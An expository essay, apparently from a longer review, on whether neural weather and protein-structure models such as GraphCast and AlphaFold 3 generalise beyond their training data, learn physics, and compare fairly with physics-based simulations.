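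One network, however, has produced storms beyond the range of its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates possible rainstorms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data and then generated 32 versions of each from its opening rainfall. Many of these versions fell in the range of duration and intensity that the developers had removed. But the developers had also given StormGen an input that specified an extreme type of storm, and producing an extreme storm on request is easier than recognising from today's weather that one is coming.

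### New to Dubai, or new to the planet?

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined three neural networks' forecasts of it. According to the ERA5 archive, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square. The 12-hour maximum there during the training period was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast peaks above 50 millimetres. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about 25 millimetres.

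GraphCast and the AIFS did not necessarily do what FourCastNet could not, because the storm was unprecedented only in Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call such an event a regional gray swan. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar storm anywhere in the data. They call learning from strong storms elsewhere "translocation" and learning from weaker local storms "extrapolation".

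To find out whether GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms or relied on similar storms elsewhere, researchers trained it further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms, the change should have made little difference. Instead, the rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although the forecast winds and pressures remained good and global accuracy on 72 other dates hardly changed.

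This is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment, because capping the rain from strong storms gives the network false information about them, whereas removing the storms gives it none. The network may simply have learned that air carrying enough water for 60 millimetres of rain yields only 30, and applied this to Dubai. The capping experiment does show that rain in other regions influences the forecast for Dubai. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require training GraphCast from scratch without the strong storms, which they did not attempt because of the cost.

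They also found that GraphCast can forecast an event badly even when the event lies within the global range of the training data. They picked the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 millimetres, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres.

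Part of the reason may be the way networks are trained, rather than novelty. A network that forecasts a small, intense patch of rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain it missed. Training on squared error therefore favours smooth, spread-out rain. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to 44 one day ahead, which is above the local record, so its five-day failure was probably due more to smoothing than to the rarity of the storm.

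In 2026 the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth summarised the research under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. A longer version of the title adds "by Learning from Other Regions", a qualification the claim needs, because the cyclone experiment suggests that the models cannot predict a storm without precedent anywhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a record for one place need not be new to a network trained on global data, so research on record-breaking heat, cold and wind has the same ambiguity.

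### Binding sites near to and far from known ones

Retraining a co-folding model to test each kind of unfamiliar case would cost too much, so researchers usually sort test cases by their similarity to a finished model's training data. Škrinjar and colleagues built the Runs N' Poses test set for this purpose, using proteins with small molecules bound to them. In *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran several models on the set's least familiar complexes and on FoldBench, a general test set.

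| Model | Success on FoldBench | Success on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61% | 29% |
| Protenix | 63% | 21% |
| ESMFold2 | 64% | 28% |

The two sets contain different complexes, so some of the gap could be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Still, a chemist with an unusual target would be unwise to expect the 60% measured on a general test. Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of four models, which raised Protenix to 26% and ESMFold2 to 29%, but the combination was no better than AlphaFold 3 alone. This isn't very surprising if the models were trained on largely the same public structures and share the same gaps.

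A related task is to find the pocket in a protein where a small molecule could bind. Portnoi, Keys and colleagues (2026), in *zPocket*, trained a small network to do this from the internal features of ESMFold2. They tested it on proteins with a pocket that first appeared in the public record in 2024 or later, and excluded already known pockets from the scoring. Despite this strict split by date, 72% of the test pockets (1,119 of 1,562) had most of their amino acids covered by an earlier pocket.

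They scored each pocket by average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks all the pocket's amino acids above the others and about 0.05 for random guessing. The average was 0.702. It was 0.803 for the most familiar pockets and 0.327 where earlier pockets covered less than a fifth of the amino acids. Since 72% of the pockets scored 0.803 and all of them together averaged 0.702, the average for the other 28% must be

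$$\frac{0.702 - 0.716 \times 0.803}{0.284} \approx 0.45$$

A company that works only on less familiar pockets should expect about 0.45, compared with the headline figure of 0.70 from a careful test by date. Most of the authors work for the company that developed the method, but this finding is easier to believe because it counts against their own product. Their network also beat the older methods at every level of familiarity, so it is still the best choice of the methods compared, even for an unfamiliar pocket.

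### How strongly does a molecule bind?

Chemists improving a drug often know where it binds and want to know how strongly. The physics-based way to estimate this is a free-energy calculation. Binding strength corresponds to a free energy, and at room temperature a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the binding ten times stronger or weaker. To compare two similar molecules, A and B, a program simulates A and gradually changes its atoms into those of B, once inside the protein and once in water. The difference in binding free energy is then

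$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G^{\text{protein}}_{A \to B} - \Delta G^{\text{water}}_{A \to B}$$

Each term comes from averaging over many snapshots of the simulation:

$$\Delta G_{A \to B} = -k_B T \,\ln \left\langle e^{-(U_B - U_A)/k_B T} \right\rangle_A$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the energies of a snapshot with A's atoms and with B's, $T$ is the temperature, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. If A and B differ a lot, a few rare snapshots dominate the average, so the program makes the change in small steps. The calculation can go wrong if the formulas for the forces are inaccurate, the simulation is too short to include an important movement of the protein, or the starting position is wrong. An unfamiliar protein is no problem in itself, but it may make each of these errors more likely.

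Free-energy calculations are too slow for screening large collections of molecules, so researchers train networks to predict binding strength directly. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* tested two of these networks, GEMS and GenScore, on new targets. It grouped the complexes in PDBbind by pocket structure, chose seven groups, and retrained the networks with one group left out at a time. The networks were consistently less accurate on the left-out group than on the standard CASF test. They still did very well on CASF after the retraining, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gap.

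Drug developers will often face this situation. For the APOE4 protein, a major genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, PDBbind contains only two complexes, and their molecules are nearly identical. A network may also learn shortcuts that work across the whole database. When *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* mapped the complexes by their learned features, binding strength and molecular weight rose together. A network that had mainly learned that heavier molecules bind more strongly could get a respectable overall score but be little help in choosing between molecules of the same weight.

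Boltz-2, a co-folding model, also predicts binding strength, using a small network that takes the larger model's internal features as input, as Portnoi and colleagues describe. A target can therefore be unfamiliar in two ways, because its structure is unlike the known ones or because nobody has measured how strongly molecules bind to it. Comparing Boltz-2 with free-energy calculations on well-studied proteins cannot show which is more accurate on a new one. Suppose a network's typical error is 1 kilocalorie per mole on familiar targets and 2 on unfamiliar ones, while the simulation's is 1.2 on both. If 90% of the targets in a test are familiar, the network's error averages 1.1, which is lower than the simulation's. On the unfamiliar targets, however, the network's predicted binding strength is typically wrong by a factor of nearly 30, and the simulation's by a factor of about 8.

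A fair comparison would include targets that appear in neither the structures nor the binding data used to train the network, and would report the results for those targets separately. It would also give both methods the same starting information. If the simulation starts from an experimental structure that the network does not get, the comparison favours the simulation. If no such structure exists, as is common for new targets, the simulation has to start from a predicted one, and any mistake in that structure carries over into the simulation.

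### Unfamiliar by which measure?

Portnoi and colleagues also sorted their test proteins by a more traditional measure of similarity, how closely the sequence matched anything in the training data. Accuracy was roughly flat until the most similar group, where it fell, probably because the team had excluded the known pockets and left only the harder ones. When the team sorted the same predictions by pocket, the score dropped from 0.803 to 0.327. Someone who had sorted them only by sequence would have concluded that the network copes well with unfamiliar proteins.

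The weather experiments have the same difficulty. FourCastNet's training data included pressures as low as those in a Category 5 cyclone, from storms outside the tropics, but its forecast still failed. GraphCast successfully forecast Dubai's 60 millimetres of rain, even though its training data had no comparable rainfall in that region. The wind and humidity during the Dubai storm were each within the range of the region's training data, and only their combination, an unusually strong flow of moisture from the south, was new. Checking one variable at a time would have missed this, but there are far too many combinations of variables to check them all.

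Results on unfamiliar cases are comparable only if the studies measure distance from the training data in the same way. Researchers also have to say what they count as training data. For OpenFold, they have to say whether it includes the alignments, and for a weather network, whether it means the records for one city or for the whole planet. They should also test another method on the same cases to show how hard those cases are.

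Researchers could measure how familiar a case is by its similarity to the training data in the network's internal representation, but they need to fix the measure before testing whether errors grow with distance. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast may represent storms from distant regions as close neighbours, in which case its forecast for Dubai was an ordinary interpolation. However, nobody knew this before the forecast succeeded. If researchers decide that a case was familiar because the network got it right, no failure can ever count against the network's ability to handle familiar cases.

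Pocket overlap passes that test, but a chemist can't calculate it for a protein whose pocket nobody has found. A chemist who used the predicted pocket instead would be assuming the prediction is right in order to decide whether to trust it.

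## Has the predictor learned the physics?

Chemists would have much less need to measure how similar a protein is to a co-folding model's training data if they knew what rule the model follows. If the model has learned the physics of binding, it should work as well on new proteins as on those it was trained on. If it copies the bound molecule's position from the most similar protein in the training data, it will fail when a new protein differs at the one place that determines where the molecule binds. Both rules could give the same answers on every case that resembles the training data.

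### A network that learned to add

Nielsen describes a small network whose rule people did find. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained it to add two whole numbers modulo 113, that is, to keep only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. At first the network memorised its training examples and did very badly on other pairs. After much longer training on the same examples, it did far better on pairs outside them.

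Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks taking the network apart to find out what had changed. Roughly, it had come to represent each number as a wave and to add two numbers by shifting one wave by the other:

$$e^{2\pi i kx/113} \times e^{2\pi i ky/113} = e^{2\pi i k(x+y)/113}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs and $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. The network's answer is the number $z$ whose wave best cancels the result, which amounts to choosing the $z$ with the highest value of

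$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(x+y-z)}{113}\right)$$

This equals 1 only when $z$ is the right sum. Some wrong answers reach 0.998, but which ones do so depends on $k$, so summing over several frequencies separates them from the right answer.

The memorised answers and the waves both fitted the training pairs, so accuracy on those pairs could not tell them apart. A test on other pairs could, but it would still reveal less than the algorithm does. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and only 113 of them add a number to itself. A network that got all 113 wrong would score about 99% on a random test. The wave rule treats every pair alike, so someone who knows that the network uses it has good reason to rule out such a gap without looking for it. They also know where the network stops being useful, since it will give 37 to a person who wants the ordinary sum of 100 and 50. (This assumes that the waves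 account for nearly everything the network does. A few memorised answers could survive alongside them.)

The network switched from memorising to the wave method because training penalised large parameters as well as wrong answers, and the wave method needs smaller ones. Such a penalty favours a general rule only if the rule needs smaller parameters than the alternative. A protein predictor might need smaller parameters to copy from related proteins than to apply the physics.

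In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call this kind of work mechanistic interpretation, which explains how the operations inside a network produce its answer. Functional interpretation instead studies how the output depends on the input. Most of what people know about protein and weather networks comes from functional interpretation. Researchers change an input in a way that should have a known physical effect, then check whether the prediction shows that effect.

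### Spoiling a binding site

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. They also ran physics-based simulations that make ATP more likely to leave the site and return, to estimate how much of the time it would stay bound.

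| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Where the networks placed ATP | Time bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | In the site (errors from 0.2 to 2.2 Å) | 61% |
| Glycine, which has no side chain | In the site, in much the same position, in all four | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | Entirely in the site in two, shifted but still drawn to it in the others | 0% |
| Amino acids of opposite size and polarity | Still in the site | 0% |

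Several of the predictions for the crowded and inverted sites had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the team repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that was not. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even before any changes were made. The other three models placed it correctly and kept it in almost the same position after every change.

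The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Masters and colleagues expected the change to remove the main forces holding ATP, but in their simulation ATP stayed bound 42% of the time because it could still touch the protein's backbone, so a network that left ATP in place may have been right. The network's predictions for the other two changes are much harder to defend.

Results were more mixed when the team changed the bound molecule. Hydrogen bonds hold glucose in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase, and the team blocked these one at a time by adding methyl groups. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, Boltz-1 kept it nearby throughout, and Chai-1 removed it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues treat Chai-1's response as the expected one, but it came too early: in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound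 81% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary glucose, and dropped to 6% only with the second. When the team replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positive groups, one positive group made little difference to any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the site, so they seem to have learned something about electric charge.

Masters and colleagues then disrupted the binding sites of all 285 complexes in the CASF-2016 set. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 had placed 78% of the ligands within 2 angstroms of the experimental position before the changes, and it still placed between 42% and 52% there afterwards, depending on the type of change. They could not identify the proteins on which this happens from the protein's family, the number of similar training examples, or the ligand's size and polarity.

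Two features of these models make the failure less surprising. First, they learn from complexes that exist. Lu and Huang point out that the confidence score for a complex is therefore conditional on the two molecules binding at all. A co-folding model can't predict that two molecules do not bind. It can only place the ligand somewhere else or give a lower confidence score. Second, the models use an alignment of related sequences. Replacing 11 amino acids in a chain of several hundred hardly affects a search for relatives, so the altered protein probably gets the same alignment as the original. Most of the network's input is then unchanged, although the physics is completely different.

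### Mutations throughout a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins. They chose replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as replacing a small water-avoiding amino acid with a large water-loving one, and concentrated them near the middle of the chain. They compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each mutant with its prediction for the original, using a similarity score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more conventionally means the same fold.

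On average, single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold when the team replaced 40% of their amino acids. Most also kept it when the team deleted 10% of the chain. Whether the training data contained relatives of the protein made no discernible difference. The team also mutated 15 proteins known to switch between folds, at the places where experiments had shown that mutations cause the switch. The predicted folds still barely changed until the team had mutated about 40% of the chain.

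AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced. Its average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced, and people commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence. Deletions lowered the score faster, from 0.76 with 1% of the chain missing to 0.48 with 10% missing.

ESMFold, which works from a single sequence without an alignment, was much more sensitive to amino acid replacements than AlphaFold 3. When 40% of one protein's amino acids were replaced, ESMFold's new prediction had a similarity score of 0.29 with its prediction for the original protein, compared with 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. Feldman and colleagues don't call ESMFold's response correct, because nobody made the mutant proteins and determined their structures.

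An unchanged prediction may be correct for a protein with only a few mutations. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* points out that even drastic mutations often leave a protein's folded shape alone and reduce its stability instead. If the protein loses enough stability, it does not fold. AlphaFold always produces a structure, so it may correctly predict the shape the protein has when folded without showing whether it folds. This defence is weaker when 40% of the chain has gone, and Feldman and colleagues think it highly unlikely to explain their results. Even if it does, low confidence is the only way the network's output could indicate that a protein doesn't fold, so the slow fall in confidence is a more serious problem than the unchanged shapes. An unchanged prediction is therefore not good evidence that a mutation will leave a protein working.

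An experiment in the opposite direction also suggests that the predictor depends on the alignment. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes proteins that a computer program evolved from random chains, so they have no natural relatives. For one of them, which had a fold unknown in nature, the study reports an average AlphaFold 3 confidence of 41.6 out of 100. When the researchers supplied an alignment built from the simulated evolution, the confidence rose to 95.9, even though the protein's amino acids and physics were unchanged.

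### An energy function inside AlphaFold 2?

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) provides the best evidence that AlphaFold has learned more about the forces that shape a protein than the findings above suggest. Those findings suggest that it predicts a protein's shape from related proteins and has learned little about the forces.

A protein generally folds into a shape with low energy. Predicting that shape from physics requires a way to score candidate shapes and a way to search through an enormous number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned the scoring and uses the alignment for the search. In their account, the alignment brings the network close to the right shape, and its later layers then improve the shape step by step, as if moving downhill on an energy surface.

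They tested this by taking the alignment away. For each of 133 proteins they had thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, entered as if it were the known structure of a related protein. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, so that these could not give the answer away. Then they scored each decoy by

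$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output})$$

The first two factors are AlphaFold's own confidence measures. The third is the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output, so the score drops if AlphaFold produces a structure unlike the decoy.

A perfect ranking of the decoys would have a correlation of 1 with their true quality. The correlation averaged 0.925 for AlphaFold's score, 0.831 for DeepAccNet (a network built for this task) and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta (a widely used physics-based program). AlphaFold predicted these proteins poorly when it had neither an alignment nor a decoy, so it could identify good structures that it could not find itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on new proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, and AlphaFold's score beat every method entered in the contest's category for this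 task.

The score also depends on the sequence. When they fixed a backbone and adjusted the amino acids to suit it, the resulting sequence matched the natural protein at 29.1% of positions, about as often as physics-based design does. Random guessing among the 20 amino acids would match at about 5%.

This is the strongest support for the hidden folding principle that Zakharova's argument assumes, but it does not show that the predictor has learned physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that has its best value near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a shape is, and they say they do not mean thermodynamic energy. A predictor that had only learned what real proteins look like could produce the same rankings, because most decoys of a natural protein look wrong in some way.

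The hypothesis is consistent with much of what happened in the mutation tests. If the alignment starts the network at the bottom of the original shape's energy valley, a search that only moves downhill may stay there even though the mutations have changed the landscape. But a network with a good energy function should then score the original shape badly, and AlphaFold 3's confidence stayed high for too long. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because Roney and Ovchinnikov studied AlphaFold 2, while Feldman and colleagues tested mutated proteins on AlphaFold 3, which has a different design.

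### Right shapes in the wrong proportions

A real energy function has a consequence that people can measure. Proteins move between shapes, and the share of time $p$ that they spend in each depends on its free energy $G$:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{-(G_A - G_B)/k_BT}$$

where $T$ and $k_B$ are again the temperature and Boltzmann's constant. Because of its random start, a co-folding model can give a different structure on each run, so it also produces shapes in certain proportions. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, compared these with the proportions in nature, using Boltz-2.

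The difficulty is that a shape with probability $p$ turns up only once in about $1/p$ runs. Hasyim adapted path sampling, a technique from molecular simulation. It takes a finished run, keeps the early steps, slightly changes the random numbers used in the later ones, and generates a new structure. It accepts the new run with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{V(\text{old}) - V(\text{new})}\right)$$

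where $V$ is a penalty that grows for shapes that have already come up often. The penalty pushes the sampling towards rare shapes. Because its size is known, Hasyim could correct for it afterwards and recover the probabilities in the original model.

The simplest case was chignolin, a designed protein of only ten amino acids. In experiments, it is unfolded about 45% of the time. Boltz-2 predicted the correct folded shape but put the chance of the protein being unfolded at 0.0025%. The odds of being folded are therefore about 40,000 to 1 in Boltz-2's prediction and 1.2 to 1 in experiments. By the formula above, Boltz-2 makes the folded shape too stable by about 6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. This is a large error, because a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes binding strength tenfold.

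Hasyim found signs of learned physics in Boltz-2's predictions for EF-Tu, a larger protein that helps bacteria build other proteins. EF-Tu has a closed and an open form, and both are in the training data. Boltz-2 also produced a half-open shape that is not in the training data, with a probability of 0.018%. One standard set of force formulas has an energy minimum at exactly that shape, although a second set does not. This is modest evidence that the network can infer how a protein gets from one known shape to another. But experiments show that EF-Tu is open when it binds the molecule GDP, and Boltz-2 gave a probability of only 0.0009% for anything near the open form. The force formulas did not explain this low probability.

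Hasyim also found memorisation in a test of three protein–ligand complexes published after the training data. The test measured how closely each sampled pose resembled a ligand in that data. In one complex, Boltz-2 found the correct pose 74% of the time without drifting towards any training example. In another, it never found the correct pose. Its poses were all 20 to 28 angstroms away and resembled the training ligands much more closely than the correct pose does. Three cases are too few to show how common each outcome is, but the second fits the broader finding in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that accuracy increases with similarity to the training data.

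The network probably gets the proportions wrong because of its training data. As Lu and Huang note, the structures in the public archive come mostly from proteins that fold and crystallise, and experimenters often freeze them first. Such data contain a lot of information about which shapes are possible but very little about how often each occurs. This may not matter to a biologist who needs only a protein's main shape, but how often the network produces a structure with a hidden pocket open is not a reliable estimate of how often that pocket opens in the real protein.

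### Disturbing a steady atmosphere

Weather networks did better on the first tests of this kind. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) used Pangu-Weather, one of the first networks to slightly outperform ECMWF's physics model. They started the network from a season's average atmospheric state, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and added one local disturbance.

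An average state does not stay put when a weather model runs forward from it, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f$$

Here $N$ is the network, $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere, and $f$ is any steady forcing they added, such as heat. Without a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar{x}$, so any change is a response to the disturbance.

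Physics limits how fast a signal can travel through air, but nothing in the network's training does, so Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once. This did not happen in any of their four experiments.

- Weak, steady heating over the tropical Pacific produced the pattern of winds known from theory, then a train of waves that spread towards the poles over 20 days.
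- A dip in pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track grew into a realistic chain of storms.
- When they lowered the pressure surface in one place and left the wind unchanged, air first rushed towards the low. Over six hours it turned until it blew around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- Weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started at least about 5 hectopascals deep. One that had intensified rapidly died out when the experimenters removed all the water vapour.

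The wind experiment is particularly useful evidence that the model has learned physics, because the weather record contains hardly any examples of a large pressure dip with no wind around it. However, Hakim and Masanam found only qualitative agreement with theory and earlier studies, and they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They also chose the four experiments subjectively, all from well-understood textbook phenomena. Success on these may not extend to less familiar conditions, since FourCastNet handled ordinary storms well but failed on the strongest cyclones.

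### The missing butterfly effect

A harder test concerns how very small errors grow. If errors always doubled in two days, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting data would add about 6.6 days to the useful length of a forecast, without limit. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster because they begin in individual clouds, where they can scramble the pattern within hours. Each improvement therefore adds less time than the last. If the first added four days, the next two, then one, and so on, the total could never exceed eight. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect and estimate that it limits weather forecasts to about two weeks.

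In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran six models from starting points that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in the starting data: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. They compared the results with ICON, a German physics-based model, run on a grid as fine as 2.5 kilometres. None of the six reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models the errors grew slowly, as though the weather were predictable indefinitely. In others they grew fast at first, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it changed when the same network ran on a different type of processor. Even NeuralGCM failed, although it computes the large-scale motion of the air from physical equations and uses a network only for the smaller processes.

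Newer models have not fixed this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent networks designed to give probabilities. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but very small errors still did not grow rapidly at first.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, and it casts doubt on the assumption that accurate forecasts are a sign of correct physics. They trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and a physics-based simulation run in reverse becomes unstable. Yet their network made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

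They traced both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. To show this, they used a standard set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. Like real weather networks, the networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast well, could run backwards and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step behaved like physics, with rapid error growth and backward runs that blew up, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

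The same thing happened in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim this growth is the real butterfly effect. At the smallest scales it exceeded what is physically possible, so some of it may be an artefact, like the noise that Selz and Craig found.

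On this account, weather networks are accurate partly because they get some of the physics wrong. They learn the average influence of small motions on large ones, without the errors that a simulation introduces by calculating the small motions. This nearly explains why the networks succeed, because it also indicates where their accuracy should end. These mistakes in the physics do little harm to forecasts today, because the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when starting errors are about a tenth of their present size. But if a meteorological agency used one of these networks to decide whether better satellites would lengthen forecasts, the answer would be far too optimistic.

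### Looking inside

None of these studies found anything in a network's parameters comparable to the waves. The researchers changed inputs, training data or random numbers and recorded the outputs. In 2023 Nielsen knew of only casual attempts to look inside AlphaFold, and the work on OpenFold mostly describes how its predictions develop during training. For example, *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that early in training the network had learned only a one-dimensional representation of each structure. This helps explain how training proceeds, but it doesn't indicate which proteins the finished network will get wrong.

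A partial view may not help much. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart argues that a network can give people an explanation only if it contains one and they have grounds for accepting it. He adds that scientists typically do not know whether a network contains one. AlphaFold 2 may well contain an energy function, and biologists can already use it to rank structures. But nobody can write that function down, so nobody can inspect it for a missing term, as they could with Rosetta's.

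Researchers have not been very good at predicting these networks' failures from general principles. Hakim and Masanam expected Pangu-Weather to break a basic physical limit, but it didn't. Masters and colleagues found failures in about half of AlphaFold 3's confident predictions but could not say which proteins were at risk. Hassanzadeh and colleagues came closest, by working out from a simple set of equations how finer training data should change a network and then finding the same changes in Pangu-Weather. But Pangu-Weather's developers already knew that its versions with shorter time steps were less accurate, so only the predicted change in error growth was new.

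## What makes a comparison with simulation fair?

Nobody can determine a weather network's limits from its parameters, so people mostly judge it by comparing its errors with a simulation's. These comparisons can disagree even though the actual weather is known within days. In 2026, several teams compared neural-network forecasts of record-breaking weather with ECMWF's physics-based ones. They drew largely on the same public archive of forecasts but reached opposite conclusions about which were better.

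### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the simulation forecast these extremes better than the networks did. An early version appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they looked up the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 archive between 1979 and 2017, roughly the period the networks trained on. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell could count twice a day, so a two-day heatwave over 1,000 cells could produce 4,000 heat records.

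Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over the whole of 2020, the networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in short forecasts. The same pattern appeared in 2018. The networks predicted too few records, and their shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects an implicit cap near the most extreme local value in the training data, which physical equations don't have. This interpretation is consistent with the cyclone experiment in which FourCastNet, trained without strong storms, forecast that strong storms would weaken.

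### An average against a single outcome

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that such a comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. Networks like GraphCast learn by minimising squared error, and the average of all the possible outcomes is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. Some networks minimise absolute error instead, for which the best forecast is the median. HRES, by contrast, calculates one possible course of the weather.

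Suppose the record for a place is 41 °C, and Friday's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42. An ideal network forecasts 40. It is always wrong by 2 degrees, so its squared error is 4. An ideal simulation forecasts 38 half the time and 42 half the time. It is exactly right in half the cases and wrong by 4 degrees in the others, so its squared error averages 8. In general, if the possible outcomes $Y$ have average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a forecast $x$ has an expected squared error of

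$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

This is $\sigma^2$ for the average and $2\sigma^2$ for an outcome drawn at random. Squared error over all days therefore favours the network even when both have the same information, as *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) warns. (AIWP and NWP stand for AI and numerical weather prediction.)

The network in this example never forecasts a record, although one occurs half the time. The simulation forecasts half of the records, and half of its record forecasts are false alarms. Averaging therefore explains why networks forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on them. On the days when the temperature reaches 42, the network's squared error is still 4 and the simulation's still averages 8. If a simulation has smaller errors on those days, there must be another reason. It might have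 better information or lean towards extremes in general, or the data used as the right answer might favour it. The network might also fall short of the true average.

For wind, another possible reason is that these networks predict the eastward and northward parts separately. If a gale is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, both parts average to almost zero, and the network forecasts a calm day.

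### The forecaster's dilemma

Checking forecasts only after disasters favours forecasters who always predict disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

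Lerch and colleagues show the effect with simulated numbers. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster knows and a part that nobody can know, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster reports the known part, which is the best possible forecast. Another ignores it and always forecasts the long-run average. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the best possible forecast.

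| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

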